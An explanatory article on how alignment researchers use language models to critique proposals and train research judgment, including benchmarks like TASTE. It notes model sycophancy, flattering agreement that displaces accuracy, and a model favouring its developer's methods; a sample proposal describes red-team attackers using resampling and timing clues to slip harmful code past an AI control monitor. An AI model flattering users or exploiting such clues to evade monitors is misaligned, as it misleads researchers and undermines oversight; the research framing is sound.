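# Language models as sparring partners for developing alignment research judgment

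## What is a sparring partner for research judgment, and why use a language model?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour. Much of the field is experimental. Researchers write tests meant to detect when a model is lying, train models to misbehave to study the misbehaviour, or attack a safeguard to see whether it works.

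Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to tell, before the results are in, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term more narrowly to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide for newcomers to the study of what happens inside AI models, also includes coming up with good ideas and keeping to a good direction. The broader sense fits daily practice better, because researchers use the same kind of judgment throughout a project to decide which odd results to investigate, which experiment would settle a doubt, and when to give up.

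A sparring partner is someone or something that argues against a researcher's ideas so that the researcher gets better at defending, revising or dropping them. Colleagues and supervisors have long played this role. Since 2023, alignment researchers have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Some want to improve their current work, some want to train their judgment, and many want both.

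### Four months on one proposal

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, runs a Fellows Program in which newcomers spend four months on an empirical safety project. A fellow's first serious decision is which research proposal to take up. A proposal is a short plan that states a problem, a research question, an approach and an expected result.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) includes an example of a research proposal written by a language model. It concerns AI control, which aims to keep a model harmless even if it is working against its operators. To test a control system, researchers play the attacker by taking a written description of the system and trying to slip harmful code past its monitor. According to the proposal, a model running inside the system would see more than the written description, including delays, signs that the system had thrown away an answer and generated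 a new one, and hints about which monitor was watching. The proposed experiment would test whether this information helps an attacker by comparing attacks under three conditions: with the description alone, with the description plus records of earlier sessions, and with the description plus the system's true settings. Building the test system would take about three weeks.

Suppose the fellow's other option starts from a complaint that Baig and colleagues also report. A team's benchmarks for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in text a model will read) show strong defences, but after release, new attacks that look nothing like the test set get through. A hypothetical proposal in response might be to collect attacks that appeared after the benchmark and measure how far each defence's score drops.

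Both sound reasonable. The control proposal has a strength that a beginner might miss. If even the true settings do not help the attacker, the project still answers its question for that kind of attack. But the answer may apply to few systems and may no longer hold when their design changes. The prompt injection proposal deals with a problem people already have, but its likely result is easy to guess (the scores will drop), and a drop would not show anyone how to build a better benchmark. A small change might fix that. Someone may also have published the result already.

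Baig and colleagues instructed their expert raters to distinguish minor faults in a proposal from disqualifying ones. A fault is minor if the researcher can fix it along the way, such as naming the wrong model or dataset, and disqualifying if the proposal needs a drastic change of direction before it yields a good project. The fellow has to tell these apart while the project is still only a proposal, and if she gets it wrong she loses four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month.

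### Why experience teaches this slowly

People mostly learn judgment by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. Olah says research taste is hard to develop because a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. That feedback is also hard to interpret, since a project can fail through bad luck or clumsy execution, and the researcher never finds out what a rejected proposal would have produced. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in their research directions well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

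Some research skills don't have this problem. A researcher who misreads a graph may find out within the hour, and Nanda advises beginners to learn skills with quick feedback first and leave taste for later. The problem is worst when choosing a project, where the stakes are also highest.

A second difficulty in alignment is that researchers may never find out whether their judgment was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, as a mathematical proof does, to fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is any good. Someone who wants to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but cannot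 safely release a dangerous model to find out. So researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker and safer models, and then argue about what the results imply. The paper puts deciding which research directions deserve effort among the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

In the control proposal, for example, the fellow could precisely measure how much more often attackers succeed when they have seen the session records. That result would describe today's models on one coding task. It would still be unclear whether it applies to a future model that really is working against its operators and, to some extent, whether she chose a good project.

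A mentor can shorten the wait. In the first of Olah's exercises, the researcher writes down a list of ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings on which they still disagree after some thought. The rating stands in for months of work. It is only a stand-in, and mentors do get things wrong. Olah quotes the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, who traced most of his research errors to the times he had listened to criticism from mentors he respected. (Olah sees a lot of truth in this, but warns of survivorship bias: people whose defiance led nowhere seldom get asked for advice.)

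The larger problem is a shortage of supervisors. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that the field lacks senior people who can supervise, and that each can take on only a limited number of juniors before supervision suffers. On its programme page, *Autumn 2026*, MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor during the ten-week programme, with messages in between. Fellows who join Anthropic's mentors there hear a round of project pitches and then have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, so they may have time for only one proper conversation about the choice.

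### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of a passage, using an enormous body of writing. The training procedure repeatedly compares the program's predictions with the real text and adjusts the program's internal numbers until the predictions are good. A program that can continue almost any text can also answer questions, because an answer is one way to continue a text.

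The prompt is the text the user gives the model to respond to. It can be one line, or a whole proposal with three related papers and a request to find the weakest assumption. Its wording matters a good deal. For example, Nanda suggests a prompt in which the researcher presents her own explanation as a stranger's claim, says it seems wrong, and asks for help giving the stranger direct feedback.

Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further. In preference training, people rate the model's answers or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to give answers people rate highly. (Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.) Preference training is a large part of why chatbots are clear and responsive, but it is also a reason to be careful with their assessments of research ideas.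 People can see whether the steps in a recipe make sense, but they usually can't tell whether an assessment of a four-month project is correct, so they tend to reward one that looks correct. Preference training can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy.

The main reason to use a language model is the quantity of feedback it can provide. A model is available at any hour, costs little, draws on a great deal of published research, and will produce a tenth objection as readily as the first. In September 2025, Nanda thought that models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices, and models have improved a good deal since. Olah's exercises already involve a similar tradeoff, in which researchers get lower-quality feedback but far more of it.

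How useful a model is for training judgment depends on what kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many. A researcher can still learn from a hundred noisy opinions if their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if the errors all lean the same way, more opinions will reinforce the wrong lesson.

### Four uses

Researchers use models against their own ideas in four main ways, and the control proposal can illustrate all of them.

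The most common is criticism. A critique is a stated objection to one specific aspect of an idea, argument, experiment or draft. The control proposal contains a good critique of its own experiment: the attacker receives all the session records at once, while a real attacker would pick up clues gradually. A fellow who reads objections like this and works out which ones matter could get better at finding a weak assumption before she spends a month building on it.

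She can also ask the model to make a full case for the other side, for instance that attackers gain so little from these clues that nobody should spend four months measuring them. Olah recommends a similar exercise without a model, in which a researcher tries to state the strongest form of a neighbouring research school's view. The skill is understanding a rival position well enough to say what evidence would settle the disagreement.

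Predictions are different because they can eventually be checked against results. Before the experiment runs, the fellow and the model each write down a probability that the session records will raise the attackers' success rate by, say, more than five percentage points. Over many forecasts, she can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Small experiments finish in hours or days, so forecasting their results can give her far more feedback than choosing projects does.

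Last, a model can review a draft. It might point out that the draft recommends hiding response times from every monitored model, although the experiment covered only one coding task. This helps researchers practise reading their own papers as a sceptical stranger would and noticing where the claims go further than the evidence.

### Better work with the model, better judgment without it

Each of these uses could help the researcher in two ways. It could improve her assisted output, such as the proposal, experiment or paper she is working on. It could also improve her unaided judgment, so that next year, without a model, she picks better projects than she otherwise would have. People who recommend sparring with a model usually hope that the two will improve together, but this isn't guaranteed.

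A researcher's results with a model could improve while her own judgment gets worse, as in this example with invented numbers. In January a fellow reads 100 pairs of old proposals whose outcomes her mentor knows but she doesn't. She picks the more successful proposal in 62 pairs when working alone and in 68 when she has a model's critiques. For the next six months she pastes every new idea into the model before forming her own view of it, drops the ideas it criticises heavily and repairs the rest as it suggests. In July she takes a new test of the same difficulty and scores 80 with the model, which its developer has improved in the meantime, but 56 alone.

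Her projects have improved, and her mentor, who sees only the proposals she brings to meetings, has good reason to be pleased. But for half a year she hasn't made the kind of judgment she was supposed to be learning to make. This would be a case of deskilling, a decline in unaided ability after working with assistance. Another fellow might write her own verdict first and then argue with the model's. She would work more slowly and perhaps produce slightly worse proposals this year, but her unaided score might rise.

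A researcher who only needs the current project to go well can reasonably set aside the risk of losing skill, because the model will still be there next year. That reasoning is weaker as a policy for the whole field, because a model's objections, unlike a calculator's answers, have to be judged. MATS found a parallel in its interviews about software engineering: senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite the result. So the value of the assistance depends partly on the skill that the assistance might erode. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to get harder. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the plan for automating alignment research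 that they examine, humans still evaluate what the machines produce and decide which research to fund.

The two kinds of benefit also need different tests. An evaluator can test whether a model improves the work by comparing proposals that researchers wrote with its help to proposals they wrote without it. Testing whether it improves the researchers themselves requires having them choose among proposals they haven't seen before, without the model's help, and comparing their choices with those of similar researchers who trained without it.

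## How have alignment researchers used models to test their ideas since 2023?

Researchers who test their ideas on models have mostly described the practice in forum posts, comments and interviews, many of them on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish informal work and argue about it. These accounts are useful for learning what people tried and what annoyed them. None of the writers measured whether anyone's unaided judgment improved, and most weren't trying to.

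### Demski's complaint

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) complained that models were useless for his own subject, agent foundations, though they helped him with programming. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and what it would take for one to be aligned. A model's code might be junk, but he could keep pointing out the problems until it worked. When he raised technical safety ideas, he got "garbage". Most of his experience was with versions of Claude released before March 2024, so his account largely covers 2023.

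The gap puzzled him, because programming and mathematical philosophy both involve turning informal ideas into formal ones. He acknowledged that models may have much less philosophy of this kind to learn from, and that it may be harder, but he doubted that difficulty fully explained the gap. Part of the trouble was that, by default, Claude and GPT-4 agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. When Claude did reason at length, it was usually wrong.

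Demski also blamed a bias toward autonomy. Companies mostly train models to take a request and deliver a finished answer, but he wanted a collaborator. His brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. He had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished explaining it, but the chatbot replied with a sensible, generic list of things to consider. The same problem spoils criticism of research, because a model's objections are no use to a researcher if it has guessed the wrong idea.

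Demski also noticed that whenever he discussed an alignment problem with Claude, it tended to suggest Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method of training a model against a written set of principles. He thought this enthusiasm was an unintended side effect of training. Whatever the cause, a researcher who asks such a model about her proposal may get an assessment biased toward its developer's research programme.

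Demski's main proposal was to pair safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. He insisted that the researchers have some approach to alignment other than making models useful for alignment research, since otherwise the effort would be circular. He also wanted richer feedback than a thumbs up or down. A researcher would highlight a faulty passage and choose or write a correction. The system would then draft an amendment to the model's standing principles and show examples of its effects, so the researcher could catch bad effects before accepting it. Experts would use their time to improve the model, which is roughly the reverse of using a model to improve the researcher.

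The post is weak evidence about what the models could do, and Demski said he had no systematic experiments. When a commenter asked for his prompt, he replied that he wasn't much of a prompt engineer. He said he typed many pages about whatever interested him, pressed enter now and then, and skimmed or ignored the answers. A reply in the same exchange reported no success with long conversations either, but good results from asking one question and then rewording and rerunning it. Demski also said in a footnote that models help beginners more than experts, so perhaps he was just a worse programmer than safety researcher.

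### Simulated readers

Late in 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a way around models' politeness about drafts. He thought it hardly worthwhile to ask a model for generic criticism, because the answers tended to be flattering or obvious. But models had trained on a great deal of LessWrong and could imitate its better-known writers, so he suggested that the site have a model comment on drafts in the voices of particular users. Authors could then address the objections a model predicted from someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, before publishing.

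In Gwern's design, the site would train a model further on its posts and comments, each labelled with its author and karma (the score from reader votes). The model would write comments on each new draft and predict their karma. The software would discard comments with low predicted karma before the author saw them, since Gwern would rather waste money on computing than waste an author's time. Separate threads would cover topics such as typos, confusing passages, related work and criticism, and all of them would disappear when the draft was published. If further training was impractical, the site could put the old posts into the prompt and store the model's processed version of them to avoid paying to process them again for every draft.

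Gwern gave no results, and warned that the model might not write good comments without some search or filtering. A member of the LessWrong team replied that they had been trying similar things internally. Karma seems an odd filter for this purpose, because it reflects what LessWrong readers like, which only partly overlaps with whether an objection is correct. Still, guessing what a particular sceptic will say is good practice, and an author could write down her own guess before reading the simulated comments.

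### Nanda's advice to beginners

An easier trick was already circulating. In *Things I have been using LLMs for*, Sotala (2025) passed on Alyssa Vance's tip that Claude won't try to flatter you if you say the idea or essay comes from your friend Bob.

Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 people, added this to his advice later in 2025. He reasons that a model tends to side with the user, so a researcher should word her prompt so that siding with her means being critical. Besides the prompt about a stranger's claim, he suggests telling the model that a friend has asked for brutal honesty and will be offended by anything less. A harsher version attributes the text to "some moron". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that feedback on one of his blog posts had included sections headed "Slight Smugness"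 and "Air of Arrogance". He suggests running both a brutal prompt and a gentler one to see whether the brutal one turns up anything new.

He told the interviewer that the method was very effective. In his written guide, he is less sure that it works for testing research arguments. He suggests having a model attack the case for a hypothesis this way, and says it "probably won't work, but might be helpful". A harsh prompt may produce more accurate criticism or just more criticism, and anecdotes aren't enough to tell which.

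Nanda also chooses carefully what the model reads first, putting the relevant papers, literature reviews or source code into the prompt. He published a folder of ready-made context files for interpretability questions, with a default file for people who don't know what they need. In September 2025 he recommended Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, which could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. For a series of posts on how he does research, he gave Gemini 200,000 tokens of his old blog posts and a long voice memo, and thanked it as a co-author.

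Nanda dictates voice memos to models because he finds it easier to think aloud, and models handle rambling transcripts well. He describes the task, his criteria and the failures he wants to avoid, and has the model turn the memo into a prompt. He also has saved prompts that make the model answer, criticise its own answer and write a second version. He advises reading only the second version, which is a sensible way to get a better draft but gives the researcher little chance to learn from the criticism.

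To check facts, Nanda gives one model's answer to a model from another company and says he suspects the answer is full of flaws. The second model may then report flaws that aren't there, which he calls the right problem to have. He is probably right for a researcher who can check each alleged flaw, but a beginner often can't and may abandon a sound argument.

He thinks junior researchers mainly gain a quicker way into a field, though he compares using models to managing "a bunch of not-very-competent interns". He wants beginners to use models actively, by summarising a paper in their own words and asking what they missed, or by having the model set exercises. If they want to learn to code, they should write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor.

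Nanda thought one group of his MATS fellows was much better than the group six months earlier, and he gave better models a good part of the credit. But he was talking about coding with a model, and the two groups were different people. To develop research taste, he suggests predicting what a mentor will say before a meeting, and stopping after a paper's introduction to guess its methods and results. He doesn't suggest using a model for this.

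### Advice posts as standing instructions

Some researchers also give models the advice that senior researchers write for junior ones. After Nanda published his series on the research process in 2025, one reader commented that they condense such posts into system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The reader shared rules they had written for Cursor, a coding program with a built-in model, and the rules included a list of research principles taken mainly from Nanda's post.

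The reader had refined the rules by repeatedly trying them on one task, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to rerun a published experiment on emergent misalignment with some examples left out of the training data. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Claude got little more than a link to the original code. It apparently hadn't managed the task with the older, simpler rules, but with the longer ones it did, and in fewer steps.

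That is a limited comparison, because the reader judged the rules on the same task they had tuned them on. They also said they hadn't worked systematically enough to know how much the rules helped, and that the rules did not yet cover a brand new research project. If a model always lists the alternative explanations, the researcher also has less need to remember to list them herself.

Workshops also teach people how to use AI for research. Jacques Thibodeau, who works on technical AI safety, has given them at organisations including MATS.

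### RoastMyPost

In late 2025 Ozzie Gooen released RoastMyPost, a free tool that runs automatic checkers on a blog post and attaches their comments to the text. It is for anyone who writes on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, not just alignment researchers. Its makers were unusually open about the kinds of mistakes it makes.

| Checker | What it does | Where its makers say it fails |
|---|---|---|
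| Fact check | Searches the web for a claim, then judges it | Often wrong for lack of context; picks narrow disputes; expensive |
| Fallacy check | Looks for common kinds of reasoning error | Too critical; sometimes misses key context; doesn't search the web |
| Forecast check | Finds yes-or-no predictions and compares the author's probability with a forecasting tool's | Few posts contain such predictions; the forecasting prompt is very simple |
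| Maths check | Recalculates equations | Mostly limited to simple arithmetic |
| Link check | Tests whether linked pages exist | Many sites block it; it doesn't test relevance |
| Spell check | Finds spelling and grammar mistakes | Confuses British and American spellings |
| Epistemic auditor | Reads the whole post, scores it and leaves up to five comments | Rough; doesn't search the web |

Many of the failures occur because most of the checkers split a post into chunks and examine each separately to save time and money. Whether a sentence is a fallacy often depends on what the author wrote earlier in the post. Gooen's team tried more autonomous agents and found them much slower and more expensive, with only marginal gains.

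One early user found that the tool had marked the main thesis of a post as false, citing as proof most of the arguments that the post set out to rebut. Another checked many of the flags on a post about farmed animals and found that almost none called for an edit. This user pointed out that a tool that confirms true claims, and wrongly rejects a few of them, isn't much help unless it also catches a good number of real errors. Gooen agreed that some of the checks were wrong and recommended using the tool to flag possible problems for a person to review.

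A writer of philosophical posts found some of the reviews useful for the more modest purpose of seeing how readers might misunderstand a draft. The user with the rejected thesis asked for a way to reply to the tool, which would be much closer to sparring than a page of flags. They wanted to correct its misreadings and see whether it could still find flaws in the argument.

### Experiments and theory in 2026

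The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. In *My LLM stack*, Dahlgren (2026), who doesn't say that she works on alignment, describes giving the same project proposal to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Only Claude gave her real pushback, saying she was underestimating how long the work would take. After some argument, she had what she considered a far better proposal. This was a single trial, but someone who had asked only one of the other three might have taken the lack of objections as a good sign.

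By this time some alignment researchers were using models for much more than criticism. In *Florian Dietz's Shortform*, written while he was a MATS fellow, Dietz says that Claude Code did most of the work on one of his experiments. He described his idea, Claude simplified it into a testable two-by-two experiment (two factors with two settings each), and he supplied the research direction and critical review. Reviewing a model's design could be good practice in criticism if the researcher takes it seriously. But reducing a vague idea to two factors is a large part of research judgment, and here the model did it. Dietz also recommends ending any important prompt by asking the model to point out whatever is unclear or could be better in the prompt itself, a habit his mentor Evan Hubinger encouraged.

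Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help to develop their successors can help alignment researchers as much.

Theorists had a different experience. In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, and a theorist who works with David Lorell replied that Lorell tried giving a model some of the work at least once a day on average. The theorist said models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that bore on the problem. They occasionally combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they could very often write useful code. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. Demski had made a similar complaint two years earlier.

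In later replies to the same question, the team said that Claude Code had begun to speed up their coding dramatically, though only in the preceding months, and that its taste was still mediocre. It was good at simple empirical tests, but they thought it would do badly if left to run their research code on its own. Another user asked whether the new Fable and Sol models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were any better at novel theory. The reply was that this was still unclear, but that both had improved at the things earlier models already did fairly well. The harsh assessment from March therefore applies to models that have since been replaced.

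In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that researchers in this field study something in the real world with almost purely mathematical methods, and are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. This probably accounts for some of the difference. An empirical researcher can often find out that a model suggested a bad experiment by running it. But if a model suggests a bad definition of an agent, every proof built on it may be correct, and the theorist has to notice unaided that the definition misses the point.

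How much models help may not depend only on whether the work is empirical or theoretical. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a theoretical piece from a MATS extension programme, credits AI with substantial help in developing the mathematics. Models may be a good deal more useful once a theorist has settled on the concepts. Demski's footnote also still applies, since people who are expert theorists but ordinary programmers would find models more helpful with programming than with theory even if the models were equally good at both.

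### How common is the practice?

There doesn't seem to be any survey of how many alignment researchers test their ideas on models. When LessWrong users argued about how many of the forum's authors use AI daily, they could only guess. One would have bet on fewer than 40%, while another thought it was probably the majority.

Surveys show that AI use is widespread among other researchers. An Elsevier survey of 3,200 researchers worldwide found that 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier, according to *Elsevier reports* in Cursor, a university news site in Eindhoven. They used it mostly to find and summarise literature, and preferred to do the creative work themselves. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists in early 2026, more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research and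 20% had adopted coding agents. Neither result distinguishes between asking a model for a summary and asking it for objections.

Without a survey, the first-hand accounts can't show what is typical. Researchers chose to write them, and someone who tried a harsh prompt twice and lost interest has little reason to write about it. Some people do post complaints, as Demski did, so the bias may not be entirely toward favorable accounts. The accounts also lack a comparison group of similar researchers who worked without a model, and a researcher who changes her prompts usually has a newer model and more experience as well.

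Any reported gains are usually in speed or in the quality of the current work. Dahlgren says her proposal improved. To find out whether she would now spot an unrealistic schedule without Claude, she would have to write another proposal and judge it herself before asking Claude.

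## Can models tell a strong alignment research proposal from a weak one?

Suppose the fellow with two proposals asks a model which one to take up. To find out how reliable its answer is, someone has to collect many pairs of proposals, have experienced researchers mark the better one in each pair, and count how often the model picks the same one. The share of pairs on which the model agrees with the researchers is its pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would average 50%.

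Baig and colleagues published a test of this kind, TASTE, in August 2026. It is the source of the control proposal and is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The best model scored 60%, and the team estimates that researchers would score 77%. Both figures depend heavily on how the team made the answer key.

### Making the answer key

The team started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, such as the complaint about prompt injection benchmarks. The team discarded poor questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because the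 team had found similarity to be a rough sign of quality.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals, four to each question. Working alone at first, they gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and stated weak, medium or strong confidence for each set of three. Then they paired up, argued about their disagreements and revised their scores. For every five questions they had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal.

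Because everyone used the same scale, the team could compare any two proposals that one person had scored, even if the proposals answered different questions. The team kept a pair only if that person had strong confidence in both ratings after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

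TASTE therefore leaves out close calls on purpose. A two-point gap is the difference between an idea that would be weak for a human researcher (a 2) and one a MATS scholar might have on a good day (a 4). The proposals a fellow actually has to choose between could easily be closer in quality.

### Scores near chance

Each model read two proposals and the instructions given to the researchers, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Fable 5 did best with 60%, Kimi K3 got 59%, and Grok 4.5 got 58%. The other 16 models got between 41% and 56%.

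With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Only Fable 5 is distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly, so the ranking of the models means very little. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, scored 56%, ahead of the much stronger Opus 5 at 51%. When the team removed every pair containing one of the four most repeated proposals, Haiku 4.5 fell to 40% and Opus 5 rose to 56%. On the 52 remaining pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers dropped to about 70%, which makes the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers look much smaller.

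Scores also varied with the prompt and the reasoning setting. Fable 5 scored 48% at a low reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but only 46% when it did not see the researchers' instructions. Opus 5 went from 51% to 62% when the prompt asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of someone else's. These differences could partly be noise. Still, a fellow who pastes in two proposals and asks which is better, with no criteria and on a fast setting, may get worse judgments than the 60% score suggests.

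Among the models tested, which were released over about nine months, the newer ones did not clearly beat the older ones. The newest came out in late July 2026. Later models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra may do better, but nobody seems to have published TASTE scores for them.

### Two faults a user can partly correct

Swapping the order of two proposals shifted the models' probabilities by an average of about four percentage points for Fable 5 and 25 for the least stable model. Models that shifted more tended to score worse. The benchmark averages over both orders, but a fellow who asks only once gets an answer that depends partly on the order. Asking again with the proposals swapped takes her almost no effort.

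The other fault is that the models mostly failed to ignore how well a proposal answered its motivating question. Both the models and the researchers were instructed to ignore this, since all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When shown the questions, Fable 5 picked correctly in 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The models' written explanations point to fit with the question as the cause, since it drove 42% of the explanations for same-question pairs and 5% of the others. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, and made no average difference on the rest.

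There were only 18 same-question pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It matters to a fellow who brainstorms several projects around one question, because she will be comparing proposals that share that question. Sometimes the better proposal answers the question less directly because its author noticed that the question was slightly wrong, and a model that rewards fit will mark it down. The fellow can leave the question out when she asks for a comparison.

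Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall choices correlated closely with their own importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but were almost unrelated to the models' own overall choices. The fellow might therefore learn more by asking a model which proposal is closer to existing work, and deciding herself how much that matters, than by asking which is better. This is a guess based on the correlations, and the team did not test it.

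### How far researchers agree with each other

The human judgments used as the standard are noisy too. Baig and colleagues measured this noise by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had scored the same proposals separately.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
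| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only where a researcher came out of the discussion strongly confident, reaching 68%, though that figure rests on about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have had a benefit beyond that of averaging. Possibly, defending their opinions showed researchers which ones held up, making strong confidence a better predictor of agreement afterwards.

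Agreement of only 53% could still reflect modest individual skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it 62% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right (0.62 × 0.62, or 38.4%) or both are wrong (0.38 × 0.38, or 14.4%), for a total of about 53%. But agreement would also be close to 53% if there were no right answer.

The team recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% they disagreed about how fully the proposal answered its question. The remaining 19%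 or so had other causes. Roughly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or a gap in someone's reading. A model with poor taste could still help with those by restating what a proposal says or finding relevant earlier work.

The 77% estimate is rough. For most pairs whose proposals came from different questions, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew an outside score for each and compared the two. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the ten-appearance cap removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends a good deal on how closely its choices match that researcher's.

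A reader on LessWrong objected that researchers beat chance only after talking to each other, while the models had no such discussion. A member of the TASTE team agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought that both people and models had too little to work with, since people spent about ten minutes on a proposal and models could not search the web. Both objections are good, and they mean that TASTE compares quick judgments. A supervisor who has thought about a project for a week may score well above 77%, and a model with a day to search may score above 60%.

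A more serious problem is that nobody has carried out the projects. TASTE marks an answer as right if it matches an experienced researcher's preference, so if the whole field overrates some kind of project, a model that also overrates it will score well.

All 135 proposals also come from one model and went through the same polishing, so they are an odd sample. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals in four areas of computer science with papers that researchers in those areas went on to publish. Expert reviewers who did not know which was which rated the models' proposals closest to the real papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two model-written proposals into a real selection round for the Fellows Program. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, but one ranked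 37th out of 74 and the other last. Good prose is therefore weak evidence that a model-written proposal is promising. TASTE does not test the reverse case, where a human colleague pitches a good idea badly.

### Citations as an answer key

Citations remove the need for a panel of experts, and they record what happened after the judgment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason better and ranked them by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared these ideas in pairs, choosing one each time, and the team turned the choices into a second ranking.

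Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly on *TastyBench*, even when told that the researcher cared only about citations. Longer summaries did not help much. With the full introduction and methods sections, which often contain hints about the results, the correlation between Gemini's ranking and the real one rose to 0.525. *TastyBench* has no human baseline, so the low scores don't show that models are worse than people. Every paper in it also had at least 20 citations, which excludes the obviously weak ones.

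Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got very different results. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In scoring, they showed the model each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

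Their best model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, and on 1,000 test pairs that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The training also helped on other tests. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair had a link to the same faculty member, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise famous authors.

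Part of the difference from *TastyBench* is probably that an abstract usually includes the results, and it is easier to back a paper that reports a large improvement than a plan to achieve one. Tong and colleagues also chose pairs with large differences in citations, across many fields, while *TastyBench* compared similar papers on one narrow topic. The fellow's proposals are more like the *TastyBench* case because they have no results yet. GPT-5.4 got four in five of the citation pairs right, while all three later GPT-5.6 models scored only 48% on TASTE.

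*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) later extended the citation approach and covers six disciplines. Models generally did better on it when they had tools for looking up bibliometric data, but such data don't exist for a project that nobody has started.

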